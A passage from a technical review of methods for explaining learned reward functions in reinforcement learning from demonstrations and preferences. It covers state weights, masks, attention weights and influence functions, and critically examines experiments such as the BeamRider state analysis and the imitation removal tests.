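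Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a three-lane highway. When the demonstration showed careful driving, the simulated driver collided less and drove faster on average with a reward built on 154 selected states than with one built on the whole state space. When the demonstration showed fast driving, selections of 134 and 139 states both gave a higher average speed but more collisions.

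The selection is easy to explain because it is based on visit counts, and rescaling a hidden code cannot change it. But a state that appears only once across all the demonstrations gets a score of 0 and passes even the strictest threshold. A selected state may also end up with hardly any reward, because the states are selected before the reward is learned.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, also learn from successes and failures, but they set each state's weight by how late it occurs in the attempt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the last step. They train a neural network to predict a state's reward, using the weight as the target if the attempt succeeded and minus the weight if it failed. The aim is to teach the agent to avoid trap states, from which it can no longer complete the task, such as when an object has fallen off the table.

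Li and colleagues report that their agents outperformed earlier methods across eight benchmarks. As an explanation, the weights provide little information beyond how late a state came. If a robot knocks the object off the table early in a long attempt, that moment gets a small weight, and the frames at the end, when nothing can be done, get the largest.

### Masks over known returns

The Deep State Identifier is closer to Zhang and Kashima's approach, because it also learns a number for each state. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, train a network to predict the return of a recorded game from its video frames. A second network, the detector, assigns each frame a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the frame by it, so that frames near 0 almost disappear. The training of the detector has three aims:

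- The return predictor should still be accurate on the masked video.
- The numbers in the mask should be small, which is the same L₁ idea as in Zhang and Kashima's loss.
- The predictor should fail on the reversed mask, which shows only the frames that the detector left out.

The third aim stops the detector from dropping important frames to keep the mask small. In a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a locked door, Liu and colleagues compared the mask with frames people marked as critical. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed frames and false alarms, was 80% with all three aims and 69% with only the first. Training was unstable with only the first two.

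The mask can also reflect what happened earlier. Frames around the opening of an ordinary door averaged 81 out of 100 when the agent had the key and 67 when it didn't. But uneventful frames averaged about 54, so the mask ranks frames better than it separates important ones from the rest.

Rescaling is less of a problem here. The mask multiplies the frames themselves, and the predictor learns from unmasked videos, so a mask value of 1 always leaves the frame as recorded. But the method needs the return of every recording, which someone with only preferences doesn't have. It also finds frames that help predict the return, and a frame can do that without earning any reward.

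The frames the detector finds can depend heavily on which agents' games it learned from. In the Atari game Pong, Liu and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions in the 30 frames with the highest mask values, and its win rate fell by 78 percentage points, compared with about 55 for 30 random frames. When they used the same detector on agents it had not learned from, win rates fell by only 31 to 40 points, less than for random frames. With a detector trained on games by several agents, the win rates of unfamiliar agents fell by 77 to 85 points.

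*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends an older masking method to groups of agents, which share the states they have masked. It counts a state as critical if random actions there change the reward substantially. Like the decision gap, this criterion measures how much the choice of action matters to an existing agent.

### Attention weights and human preferences

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learn weights from preferences, as Zhang and Kashima do, but use a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its attention mechanism assigns each step t in a segment a positive weight wₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The model's score for a segment is the weighted sum of its rewards:

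Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, while the weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps. The same state can therefore have a large weight in one segment and a small one in another. Zhang and Kashima's weight depends only on the state's code, which makes it easier to rank states across a whole dataset.

In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues found that the weights spiked where the robot turned towards the goal and where it flipped over. The researchers provided the preferences themselves. Agents trained on their learned reward scored 49 on average across four mazes, compared with 20 for agents trained on an ordinary preference-based reward and 59 for those trained on the benchmark's own reward. Agents trained with a reward model that had memory but equal weights scored only 24, so memory alone probably doesn't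 explain the improvement, though the models also differed in design.

Kim and colleagues train the agent on the reward r̂ₜ alone, without the weight wₜ. A viewer can therefore use a large weight to identify the moment that decided the predicted preference, but not to tell how much reward the agent will get there. In Zhang and Kashima's model, by contrast, the weight is a factor of the reward itself.

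Making the weights add up to 1 prevents them all from shrinking together, but different combinations of weights and rewards can still give the same score. For example, two steps with rewards of 2 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 2, as do rewards of 1.25 and 5 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Fitting one reward function to many segments limits these combinations. Comparing scores still can't reveal a constant added to every reward, even between segments of different lengths, because the constant raises every score by the same amount.

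*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses attention weights from a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. The reward model is encouraged to divide each segment's return in proportion to those weights. This improved learning, but Verma and Metcalf point out that states important to the world model may not be important to a person, and that people may disagree with each other.

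People may instead judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fell short of the best ones available, rather than by adding up its rewards. Yu and colleagues describe models of this kind. The decisive moments would then be bad choices, and a state's importance would depend on the values of its actions, as it does with the decision gap.

### Weights from outside the reward model

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary preference model gave almost the same reward to every step in a segment, although the true reward varied sharply. A preference label indicates only which segment should have the higher total reward, so once the totals are in the right order, training does little to identify which steps made the difference. Gao, Shi and colleagues also consider the Preference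 Transformer's attention weights hard to interpret, since these too are learned only from labels on whole segments.

The method compares each step with an expert demonstration and gives more weight to steps that are closer to their nearest match in it. With one demonstration and 100 preference labels, a simulated robot arm learned to close a box in 47% of attempts, against 2% with the ordinary model. In another task, the distribution of learned rewards was also much closer to that of the true rewards.

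These weights don't depend on a learned code, so rescaling can't change them. But they measure resemblance to an expert, which is a poor guide to how much bad states matter. If the expert never loses a life in BeamRider, a frame in which the ship explodes has no close match in the expert's play and gets a low weight, although a person comparing two segments would probably care a lot about it. Zhang and Kashima's weights, by contrast, can be large for both good and bad states.

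Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, return to the consequences of actions, but ask about small errors only. They train an adversary that nudges a robot's actions, within a fixed limit, to make the task fail. A state's score is the increase in the estimated risk of failure under the worst nudge it can find:

C(s) = max Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a)

Here a is the expert's action, δ is the nudge, and Q̄ is higher when failure is more likely. When a robot picks up a hammer, the score peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. The decision gap peaks later, during contact with the hammer. Ciftci and colleagues argue that the gap depends on actions the robot would never take, while their score concerns errors it might make. They use the scores to give critical states more weight when training a robot to imitate the expert. The method requires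 a success or failure label for each attempt, but someone checking a learned reward may not have an agreed definition of success.

Learned weights are not yet standard even in new work on preferences. *PAWS* (2026) gives every step in a segment the same weight, acknowledges that this works less well when good and bad actions are mixed, and leaves learning a weight for each step to future work.

For language models, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applies the same idea to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer. It prompts the model to judge which of two answers is better and records how much attention each token receives. It repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, averages the results, and uses the averages to weight the tokens when it trains the model on the preferences. Because the weights come from the model before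 this training, they show what mattered to its initial judgement, which may differ from what the trained model rewards.

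## What the weighted states showed in experiments

A model can predict preferences well and still produce weights that mean little, so experiments have to test whether the weights are meaningful. Zhang and Kashima examined the most heavily weighted states in BeamRider and deleted heavily weighted states from recordings of expert robots. They also trained agents on the learned rewards to see whether the method hurts performance.

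### Preferences without people

The experiments use 17 datasets that other researchers had recorded. Eight come from four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), with one expert dataset and one from a mediocre agent for each robot. The other nine come from Atari games. For each dataset, Zhang and Kashima drew 250 trajectories at random, cut three segments of 60 steps from each, and picked 5,000 random pairs from the 750 segments.

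A program labelled each pair three times, so the labels contain random errors but not the systematic errors that people tend to make.

Kim and colleagues found that labels computed from the true reward can mislead. On every task, their own labels for pairs of robot segments often disagreed with the computed ones. In one maze example, the person considered which way the robot was heading, which did not affect the computed label. Ordinary reward models also did worse with human labels than with computed ones on some of the easier tasks. Zhang and Kashima's results apply to a judge who only adds up rewards, and weights learned from people could be different.

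### Sixty moments in BeamRider

On every dataset, at least half of the weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Zhang and Kashima take this as confirmation that the L₁ penalty worked. It probably did, but whether 0.1 is small depends on the size of the codes, which the loss doesn't determine.

A heatmap for BeamRider shows the weights in 60 segments, half from the training data and half new. Each row is a segment and each cell is a state. Neighbouring cells mostly have similar colours, which is the effect the L₂ penalty should have. In one stretch with large weights, a missile is closing in on the ship while enemies are present. In another, with weights near zero, the ship fires into open space.

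They then took the state with the largest absolute weight in each segment, looked at it together with the states just before and after, and sorted the 60 results by eye:

| What the state showed | Number of states | Zhang and Kashima's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The player's ship destroyed | 15 | Critical |
| Missile launched with enemies present | 10 | Critical |
| Enemies approaching | 7 | Critical |
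| Enemy destroyed | 7 | Critical |
| Enemies and enemy missiles approaching | 2 | Critical |
| Missile launched among enemies and enemy missiles | 2 | Critical |
| Enemy destroyed among enemies and enemy missiles | 2 | Critical |
| Ship flying in open space | 7 | Not critical |
| Screen flicker and nothing else | 5 | Not critical |
| Missile launched in open space | 3 | Not critical |

In total, 45 of the 60 states (75%) looked critical. This figure is hard to interpret because nobody sorted 60 random frames the same way for comparison. If enemies are on the screen most of the time, many random frames would also look critical. The 15 states showing a destroyed ship are better evidence, since ship losses take up only a small part of a game.

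The procedure also picks one state from every segment, even if nothing happens in it. That could explain some of the ten states in open space, though Zhang and Kashima describe the weights in the failed cases as large.

The verdicts are about the game, so the learned reward could still be wrong in a state judged "critical". BeamRider's true reward is the points scored, and losing a ship does not reduce the score, so the computed labels never penalised the loss itself. A segment in which the ship explodes probably contains fewer kills, which is enough to make the explosion useful for predicting the label. Zhang and Kashima count the destroyed ships, the largest group, as successes, but the learned reward may differ from the true one in these states. The difference is probably harmless, because a player who keeps the ship can go on scoring.

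Brown and colleagues found the same events without weights by searching BeamRider recordings for the frames with the highest and lowest learned reward. The highest showed an enemy ship being destroyed, and the lowest showed an enemy shot destroying the player's ship.

### Late penalties and a flickering screen

The selected states exposed two faults in the learned reward, one of which is timing. When the player loses a ship, the selected state comes after the number of remaining lives has dropped, but Zhang and Kashima would have preferred the moment the missile hits.

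The training data provide little evidence about when the penalty should occur. Moving it from the hit to a few frames later changes the return of a 60-step segment, and therefore the predicted preference, only if the segment starts or ends between those two moments.

The screen display may also be the cause. Zhang and Kashima mention covering the game score, so that the model can't read the answer off the screen, but they don't mention covering the lives counter. Brown and colleagues covered the score, the lives, the sector number and the number of enemies left. If the lives were visible, Zhang and Kashima's model may have learned to respond to the counter instead of the missile. Retraining the model with the counter covered would show whether it did.

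More detailed labels could also help. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns which steps break a safety rule from labels that record only whether a trajectory has broken it so far. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. The model splits the predicted probability of no violation into one factor per step, and a factor far below 1 marks a step where that probability drops sharply. Comparing shortened segments could similarly narrow down the start of an event in BeamRider.

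A penalty that arrives a few frames late makes little difference to an agent in training, but it matters more to a viewer, who sees what happened after the mistake instead of the mistake itself.

The other fault is that the model gave screen flicker a large weight even when nothing else was happening. The screen flickers when a ship or an enemy explodes, so flicker helps to predict the preferences. As in the truck example, the reward responds to the wrong one of two things that occur together. Nobody would have thought to ask about flicker in advance, so this is the best evidence that people can learn something about a reward by looking at selected states.

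The pictures don't show whether the model rewards or penalises flicker. Flicker accompanies both good and bad explosions, and the ranking uses only the size of the weight. Zhang and Kashima present both faults as hints for improving reward learning but don't report a corrected model. *Masked IRL* (2025) offers a possible fix, which is to add random noise to parts of a state that should be irrelevant and penalise any resulting change in the learned reward. For BeamRider, that would mean adding artificial flicker to ordinary frames.

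### Deleting the states and training an imitator

Sorting pictures by eye gives no measure of how well the weights identify important states, so Zhang and Kashima devised a removal test. They reasoned that if a state is indispensable to an expert's performance, an agent that learns from the expert without seeing that state should do worse. The test has four steps:

1. Rank all the state-action pairs in the expert recordings by the size of their weight.
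2. Delete the top 10%.
3. Train an imitator on the rest. It learns by behavioural cloning, which means predicting the expert's action from the state.
4. Measure the imitator's score, then repeat with 20%, 30% and 40% deleted.

The experiment compared this with deleting pairs at random and with deleting those with the largest absolute learned reward. A larger drop in the imitator's score indicates a better ranking, because the deleted pairs mattered more to the task. The recordings have to come from experts, because deleting a bad player's mistakes could improve the imitator. The Atari data contain no expert play, so the test covers only the four robots. There is therefore no deletion result for BeamRider, the one game with sorted pictures.

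| Robot | Random deletion | Deletion by absolute reward | Deletion by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No loss at 40% | Little effect (text); effective (caption) | Large drop from 10% |
| Walker2d | No loss at 40% | Little effect (text); effective (caption) | Large drop from 10% |
| Hopper | No loss at 40% | Effective after 20% (text); not effective (caption) | Large drop from 10% |
| Ant | About 10% loss at 40% | Not discussed (text); not effective (caption) | Effective |

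Zhang and Kashima's text and figure caption contradict each other about absolute reward. Whichever is correct, weight did well on all four robots and absolute reward did not.

One proposed explanation is that states with large rewards represent the accomplishment of a task and not the decisions that led to it. That would make sense for a maze with a goal, but a running robot earns reward at every step and never reaches a finish. A simpler explanation is that the ranking by absolute reward depends on the reward's zero point, which is poorly determined.

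### What the removal test measures

The imitator copies actions and never uses the learned reward. Zhang and Kashima chose it so that the reward function would not affect the score. As a result, the test measures how important a state is to performing the task, which can differ from how important it is to the reward.

Suppose someone ran the test on expert BeamRider play, where flicker affects the learned reward. A faithful explanation should include flicker. But deleting frames that show only flicker would hardly hurt an imitator's performance, so the test would favour weights that ignored this fault in the reward. The test could also pass a wrong reward. A reward for trucks could put its largest weights on merges behind trucks, and deleting those merges would severely harm the imitator's performance. Zhang and Kashima don't discuss either problem.

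The experiments also don't establish whether the damage comes from which states were deleted or from the pattern of the deletions. The L₂ penalty gives neighbouring states similar weights, so deleting by weight removes whole runs of neighbours, whereas random deletion leaves gaps that are easy to fill in from nearby states. With 40% of the data deleted at random, the chance that ten particular neighbours are all deleted is about 1 in 10,000.

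The difference is larger for a walking robot because its stride repeats. The weight depends only on the state, so if the moment a foot lands gets a large weight, the test deletes that moment from nearly every stride in the recordings. This leaves the imitator with almost no examples of what to do then. Losing almost any other phase of the stride might do as much damage.

Deleting states by absolute reward is a partial control. Like the weights, the reward depends only on the state, so this deletion also removes similar states together, but it did less damage overall. This suggests that the weights carry some extra information about the task, though it is hard to judge how much because the text and the caption disagree.

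A fairer comparison would delete random runs of the same lengths as the weighted ones. Another would rank the states with an untrained weighting network, which would also tend to give similar states similar weights. If deleting the states chosen by the trained weights still did much more damage than either alternative, the result would be convincing.

Whether a method looks successful can depend on the control. In the Pong test by Liu and colleagues, four older methods of choosing frames lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, while random frames lowered it by about 55. Without the random frames, a drop of 30 points would look like a success. The setups may differ, though, because Liu and colleagues took the results for the four older methods from an earlier paper.

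### Masking states in the reward model

A more direct test would leave out the imitator. It would mask the selected states and check whether the reward model still predicts the same preferences. For a single state in Zhang and Kashima's model, the equations already give the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula can be rewritten as:

log [P / (1 − P)] = G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)

Each return G is a sum of state rewards, so removing a state s from the first segment lowers the right-hand side by R(s). In the earlier example, the difference is 3.4 and the predicted probability is 0.97. Removing the enemy, which is worth 1.6, lowers the difference to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86. Removing a state with a reward of zero would change neither, even if its weight were large.

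Masking single states would therefore rank them by absolute reward, the measure that did worse in the removal test. The two tests would favor different measures because masking concerns the learned reward, while removal concerns imitating an expert. Masking is more relevant for someone who wants to know what the reward responds to, but Zhang and Kashima didn't run that test.

The result of masking depends on what fills the gap. If every state had 2 extra points, cutting out the enemy would lower the return by 3.6 instead of 1.6. Replacing the enemy with a frame of open space lowers the return by 1.6 with or without the extra points, because the open space would have them too. So a neutral replacement is better than an empty gap.

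Time-series researchers use tests of this kind. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) replaces the highest-ranked measurements with averages and tracks how much the prediction error rises. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses several replacements, including zeros and the training average, and uses random and reversed rankings as controls.

A masked input can also be unlike anything in the model's training data, which may change the output for that reason alone. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) notes that methods based on retraining address this. To test a reward model learned from preferences, one could replace the top-weighted states in all the segments, train a new reward model on the altered segments, and measure how well it predicts held-out preferences. Zhang and Kashima's test also uses retraining, but it retrains an imitator instead of the reward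 model.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted parts of the input to language reward models that score solutions to maths problems. These models were trained on correctness labels, not preferences. Deleting the question changed the scores least, and deleting all the working except the final answer changed them most. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.1% without the question and 66.5% with it.

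When Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in the question so that it contradicted the solution, the scores moved much more than when they deleted the question. The small effect of deletion therefore doesn't show that the question hardly matters. Similarly, removing a state might have little effect on the preference even if replacing it with a different state would change it.

Brown and colleagues masked small patches of the screen and measured the change in the learned reward. In the BeamRider frame with the highest reward, the patches that affected the learned reward showed the approaching enemies and the shot that destroyed one of them. The same procedure could show whether Zhang and Kashima's model was responding to the lives counter.

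*RewardExplainer* tests written explanations of language reward models in two ways. It adds the behaviour that an explanation names to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both scores move as expected. For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 36% of the time, and those of the best explainer trained on feedback from such tests passed 48% of the time. Plausible explanations often fail a direct test, which is a reason not to rely on the BeamRider pictures alone.

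When labels are simulated, the true reward of every step is known, so an even simpler check is to compare the learned rewards with the true ones step by step. Low and colleagues did this with their simulators and found that the learned credit corresponded to the actual violations. Zhang and Kashima could have done the same, but they don't report such a comparison.

### What the weights cost in performance

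The penalties force the model to ignore most states, which could make the learned reward worse. To find out, Zhang and Kashima trained agents on it and compared their true scores with those of agents trained on an ordinary preference model, which adds up rewards without weights. The table gives eight of the 17 results, as averages over five runs with standard errors:

| Task | With weights | Ordinary model |
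|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 21 ± 14 | −9 ± 5 |
| Seaquest | 108 ± 49 | 156 ± 34 |
| BeamRider | 4,438 ± 797 | 4,681 ± 950 |
| Pong | −19.9 ± 0.7 | −19.9 ± 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre data | 5,374 ± 29 | 5,124 ± 17 |
| Hopper, mediocre data | 1,589 ± 127 | 1,730 ± 17 |
| Ant, mediocre data | 3,111 ± 116 | 3,287 ± 112 |
| Walker2d, expert data | 4,964 ± 6 | 4,971 ± 8 |

The weighted model had the higher average on ten of the 17 datasets. Zhang and Kashima count nine, apparently overlooking a small lead on the expert HalfCheetah data. In Pong, the two rewards tied at −21, the score for losing every point, so neither taught the agent to play.

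The most striking gain was in Boxing, where the agent trained with weights landed more punches than it took, while the agent trained on the ordinary model took more than it landed. This gain is about twice its standard error. In Seaquest, the weighted model's score was 31% lower than the ordinary model's, but the loss is smaller than its standard error, so five runs are too few to tell whether the weights hurt performance in that game.

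Zhang and Kashima name Seaquest, Hopper and Ant with mediocre data, and Walker2d with expert data, as the cases with more than a small loss. The results give little support to their suspicion that dense rewards, like those of the running robots, cause these losses. The loss on Walker2d is only 0.15%, and the clearest gain across the 17 datasets is on HalfCheetah, another running robot.

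## Training examples whose removal would change the reward

A state weight in Zhang and Kashima's model describes how a finished reward model treats a state, but not which training examples produced that reward. Those can be found by measuring each example's influence, which is the change in the learned reward after removing the example from the training data and retraining. The most influential examples are therefore another kind of sample to show a person, though each is a whole demonstration or a ranked pair rather than a single frame.

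Measuring influence directly would take 5,000 more training runs for one of Zhang and Kashima's datasets, one for each ranked pair removed. Neural networks also vary slightly between training runs, which could hide the effect of removing a single pair.

### A shortcut that avoids retraining

Influence functions estimate the change from a single trained model. They come from statistics, where researchers used them in the 1970s to find outliers, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The idea is to give one example a tiny amount of extra weight, work out how fast the model's parameters respond, and extrapolate to removing it altogether. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the general formula:

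dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here θ is the model's parameters, ε is the extra weight on example i, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss, which points in the direction that makes the model fit the example worse. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. Removing one of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N.

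The formula is much simpler for maximum-entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Let f(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory τ, so that R(τ) = θ · f(τ), and let f̄ be the mean feature counts of the N demonstrations.

1. Training picks the θ that maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is θ · f̄ − log Z(θ).
2. The derivative of log Z is the mean feature counts that the model predicts, E[f]. At the best θ, the prediction therefore matches the data: E[f] = f̄.
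3. With extra weight ε on demonstration i, the condition becomes (1 + ε) E[f] = f̄ + ε fᵢ.
4. E[f] changes with θ at a rate C, the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 gives dθ/dε = C⁻¹(fᵢ − f̄).

Setting ε to −1/N gives the estimated effect of removing demonstration i:

Δθ ≈ −(1/N) C⁻¹(fᵢ − f̄)

A demonstration with exactly average features has no influence, and the further its features are from the average, the more influence it has. C⁻¹ increases this influence in directions where trajectories hardly vary. If two features coincide on every possible trajectory, as trucks and large gaps do on some roads, C has no inverse, and no amount of data from those roads can determine separate weights for them.

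### Two paths and ten demonstrations

Suppose ten drivers choose between path A and path B, and eight take B. The only feature is 1 for B and 0 for A, so its weight θ is B's reward advantage over A. The maximum-entropy model must match the 8-to-2 odds, so θ = ln 4, or about 1.39. The feature's mean is 0.8 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

For a driver who took A, the shortcut gives −(1/10) × (0 − 0.8) / 0.16 = +0.50. For one who took B, it gives −(1/10) × (1 − 0.8) / 0.16 = −0.125. In this example retraining is easy, so the estimates can be checked:

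| Driver dropped | Remaining split (B to A) | B's new advantage | True change | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took A | 8 to 1 | ln 8 = 2.08 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| Took B | 7 to 2 | ln 3.5 = 1.25 | −0.13 | −0.125 |

The shortcut ranks the drivers correctly but underestimates the effect of the rare ones, because dropping one of only two drivers is not a small change. With 100 drivers, 20 of whom took A, dropping one of those 20 would change the advantage by 0.051, and the shortcut estimates 0.050.

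The shortcut's estimates are less reliable for groups. Its estimates for the two drivers who took A add up to a change of 1.0. But removing both would leave eight drivers who all took B, and no finite advantage fits that data, so the learned reward would grow without limit.

In this example the shortcut reduces to 1 divided by the number of drivers who took the same path, which is 1/2 for A and 1/8 for B. A large influence therefore only means that few others did the same thing. The eight drivers on B are typical of what the reward captured, but each has little influence because seven others took the same path. A viewer who saw only the two most influential recordings would see two cars take A and might conclude that the reward favours A. The display therefore also has to give the direction of the effect, for example that removing one of these drivers would increase B's advantage. A driver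 who had a good reason to take A also gets the same influence score as one who missed a turn.

### Dividing a demonstration's influence among its states

A trajectory's feature counts are the sum of the features of its states, so its influence splits into one piece per state. If all trajectories have the same length, the piece for the state at step t is:

−(1/N) C⁻¹(φ(sₜ) − f̄ₜ)

φ(sₜ) is the state's features and f̄ₜ is the mean features of all the demonstrations at that step. Suppose both paths have the same first and last state, but A goes through a tunnel and B over a bridge, and the feature counts bridges. For a driver who took A, the whole +0.50 then belongs to the tunnel, since the demonstrations don't differ anywhere else.

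Another way to divide it is to compare each of the three states with a third of the overall mean, which would give the start, the tunnel and the end about 0.17 each. The total is the same, but the start then looks as important as the tunnel. Comparing states at the same step is more sensible here, though it would work badly if one driver reached the tunnel a few seconds later than another.

Scores for single states have been disappointing in practice. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) scored individual state-action pairs in robot demonstrations by their influence on a robot trained to copy actions. The scores were noisy, and the top of the ranking was full of near-duplicates, such as moments when the robot grasps an object, while reaching movements dropped out. Averaging the scores over each trajectory and selecting whole trajectories worked better. Picking ten influential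 states to show a person would run into the same problem, and all ten could show a grasp.

### Surprising labels have more influence

For ranked pairs, the same derivation gives a formula with one extra factor:

Δθ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹(1 − Pᵢ) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other one, and Pᵢ is the probability the trained model gives the recorded answer. In the BeamRider example, Pᵢ is 0.97, so the factor 1 − Pᵢ is 0.03. If the wrong answer had been recorded and the model's prediction were the same, the factor would be 0.97 and the pair would have about 30 times as much influence. The most influential pairs are therefore often those the model gets wrong, and some of those are mislabeled.

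Min and colleagues checked this on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful answers. They estimated each pair's influence on how well a reward model recognises good concise answers, and took the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. Human annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged 38 of the other flagged labels correct and 15 a tie, so a high score justifies reviewing a pair but not deleting it. Min and colleagues looked only for harmful pairs, and pairs with a large helpful influence may contain far fewer mistakes.

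The scores also depend on what the influence is measured on. In a separate test, Min and colleagues changed 6.6% of the labels in a training set to favour longer answers, then tried to find the changed labels. Influence ranked a changed pair above an unchanged one 80% of the time when they used validation pairs with good concise answers from the same dataset. With validation pairs from a different dataset, the figure was 62%, compared with 50% by chance. Explaining a reward would mean measuring influence on the reward of a particular state or answer, and the list of influential examples would differ between states or answers.

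### Explaining one answer by similar comparisons

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Deep State Identifier) start from a single bad answer given by a language model tuned on a learned reward. The model presumably gives this answer because the reward model rates it highly, and the researchers look for the training comparisons responsible.

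They describe each answer by the numbers in the reward model's last hidden layer, because the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each training comparison then becomes the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The algorithm looks for a few comparisons near the bad answer that combine to reproduce it:

1. Find the point closest to the answer's features that is a weighted average of all the training comparisons. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
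2. Rank the comparisons by their distance from that point.
3. Add the nearest comparison to an initially empty set.
4. Check whether some weighted average of the set reproduces the point. If not, go back to step 3.

Suppose two comparisons have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the bad answer has the vector (1.5, 1), which is half of the first plus half of the second. If the reward vector is (1, 1), the preferred answers lead by 3 and 2 points, and the bad answer's reward is the average of those leads, 2.5.

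In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user has an interview at a relaxed coffee shop but wants to look professional, and the model suggests soft leggings and a cropped sweater. In one comparison that the algorithm found, a user had asked for comfortable, casual trousers, and the preferred answer recommended leggings. In another, the preferred answer told someone preparing for an interview to see a stylist. The first label is reasonable for its own question, so an explanation like this can reveal good advice that the model applied in the wrong place, and it is easy to read.

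However, the method measures resemblance and doesn't estimate how the reward would change if a comparison were removed from the training data. If it could be applied to the two-path example, it would explain B's high reward by the drivers who took B, although removing a driver who took A changes the reward more than removing one who took B.

The set also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding (1.5, −1) to the features of every answer leaves the differences between answers, and therefore the predicted preferences, unchanged. But it moves the bad answer to (3, 0), where the first comparison alone explains it. This follows from the equations, though Liu and colleagues don't discuss it. The same ambiguity made the ranking by absolute reward unreliable.

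### Did those comparisons cause the reward?

Liu and colleagues tested the explanations by making the reward model unlearn the comparisons they had found, which were about 2% of its training data. They did this with negative gradients, small training steps that make the recorded preferences less likely. They then tuned the language model on the new reward for the prompts that had received bad answers, with a penalty to keep it close to its old behaviour on the other prompts.

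On the prompts with bad answers, the new model's answers beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of cases, across four combinations of model and task, two training algorithms and two judges. Answers to new prompts also improved. Liu and colleagues conclude that the explanations have high fidelity, meaning they identify the true causes.

The method does seem to improve the models, but there are several reasons to doubt that conclusion:

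- The language model got extra training on exactly the prompts where it was later tested.
- Those prompts were in the test because the old answers had scored badly, so a fresh attempt would probably have scored better anyway. One of the two judges was the same model that had flagged the old answers.
- The new model also improved where the explanations had nothing to explain. Bad answers made up 24% to 29% of the prompts, and the win rates on all prompts together were 62% to 79%. The win rates on the prompts with satisfactory answers must therefore have been roughly 60% to 78%. Liu and colleagues suspect a slight decline on those prompts, but their figures point to an improvement.

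To settle much of this, one could unlearn the same number of random comparisons, tune the language model in the same way and see whether it improves as much. Neither Liu and colleagues' experiments nor their appendix includes this control. The appendix's one ablation drops the penalty that protects the other prompts. Win rates then rise to 83–92% on the prompts with bad answers but fall to 32–51% overall. This shows that the penalty is needed, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm chose the right comparisons.

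Unlearning by negative gradients also differs from removal, because enough negative steps teach the model the opposite preference, while removing a comparison only stops it from affecting the reward. Even with a random control, the experiment wouldn't measure influence as defined above. That would require retraining the reward model without the comparisons.

### How reliable the estimates are in deep networks

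The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks meet neither assumption, but maximum-entropy IRL with linear features meets both, as long as C has an inverse and the demonstrations don't all agree. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters also meets both, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for this simple classifier.

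*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates for image classifiers with the results of actual retraining. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for a network with 50 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photos, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

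Part of the problem was how the estimates were tested. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network a little more on all the data, without removing anything, the loss on one test image dropped by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photo in a million. The averages also make the estimates look somewhat worse for explanation than they are. In the small network, the estimates were accurate for the highest-scoring examples, which are the only ones a viewer would see, and much worse for ordinary ones.

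Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources. Two are ordinary approximation errors: the formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and software can only approximate H⁻¹. These turned out to be small. The other three are differences between what the formula estimates and what retraining measures:

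- Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained model.
- To make H invertible, researchers add a term that keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- Most networks stop training early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

Bae and colleagues then defined a modified question that fits the formula better. It asks how the trained model would change to fit one example less well, while keeping its predictions on the training data and its parameters as close as possible to what they were. The estimates agree with the answer to this question far better than with retraining, as these rank correlations on handwritten digits show:

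| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained model | Modified question |
|---|---|---|---|
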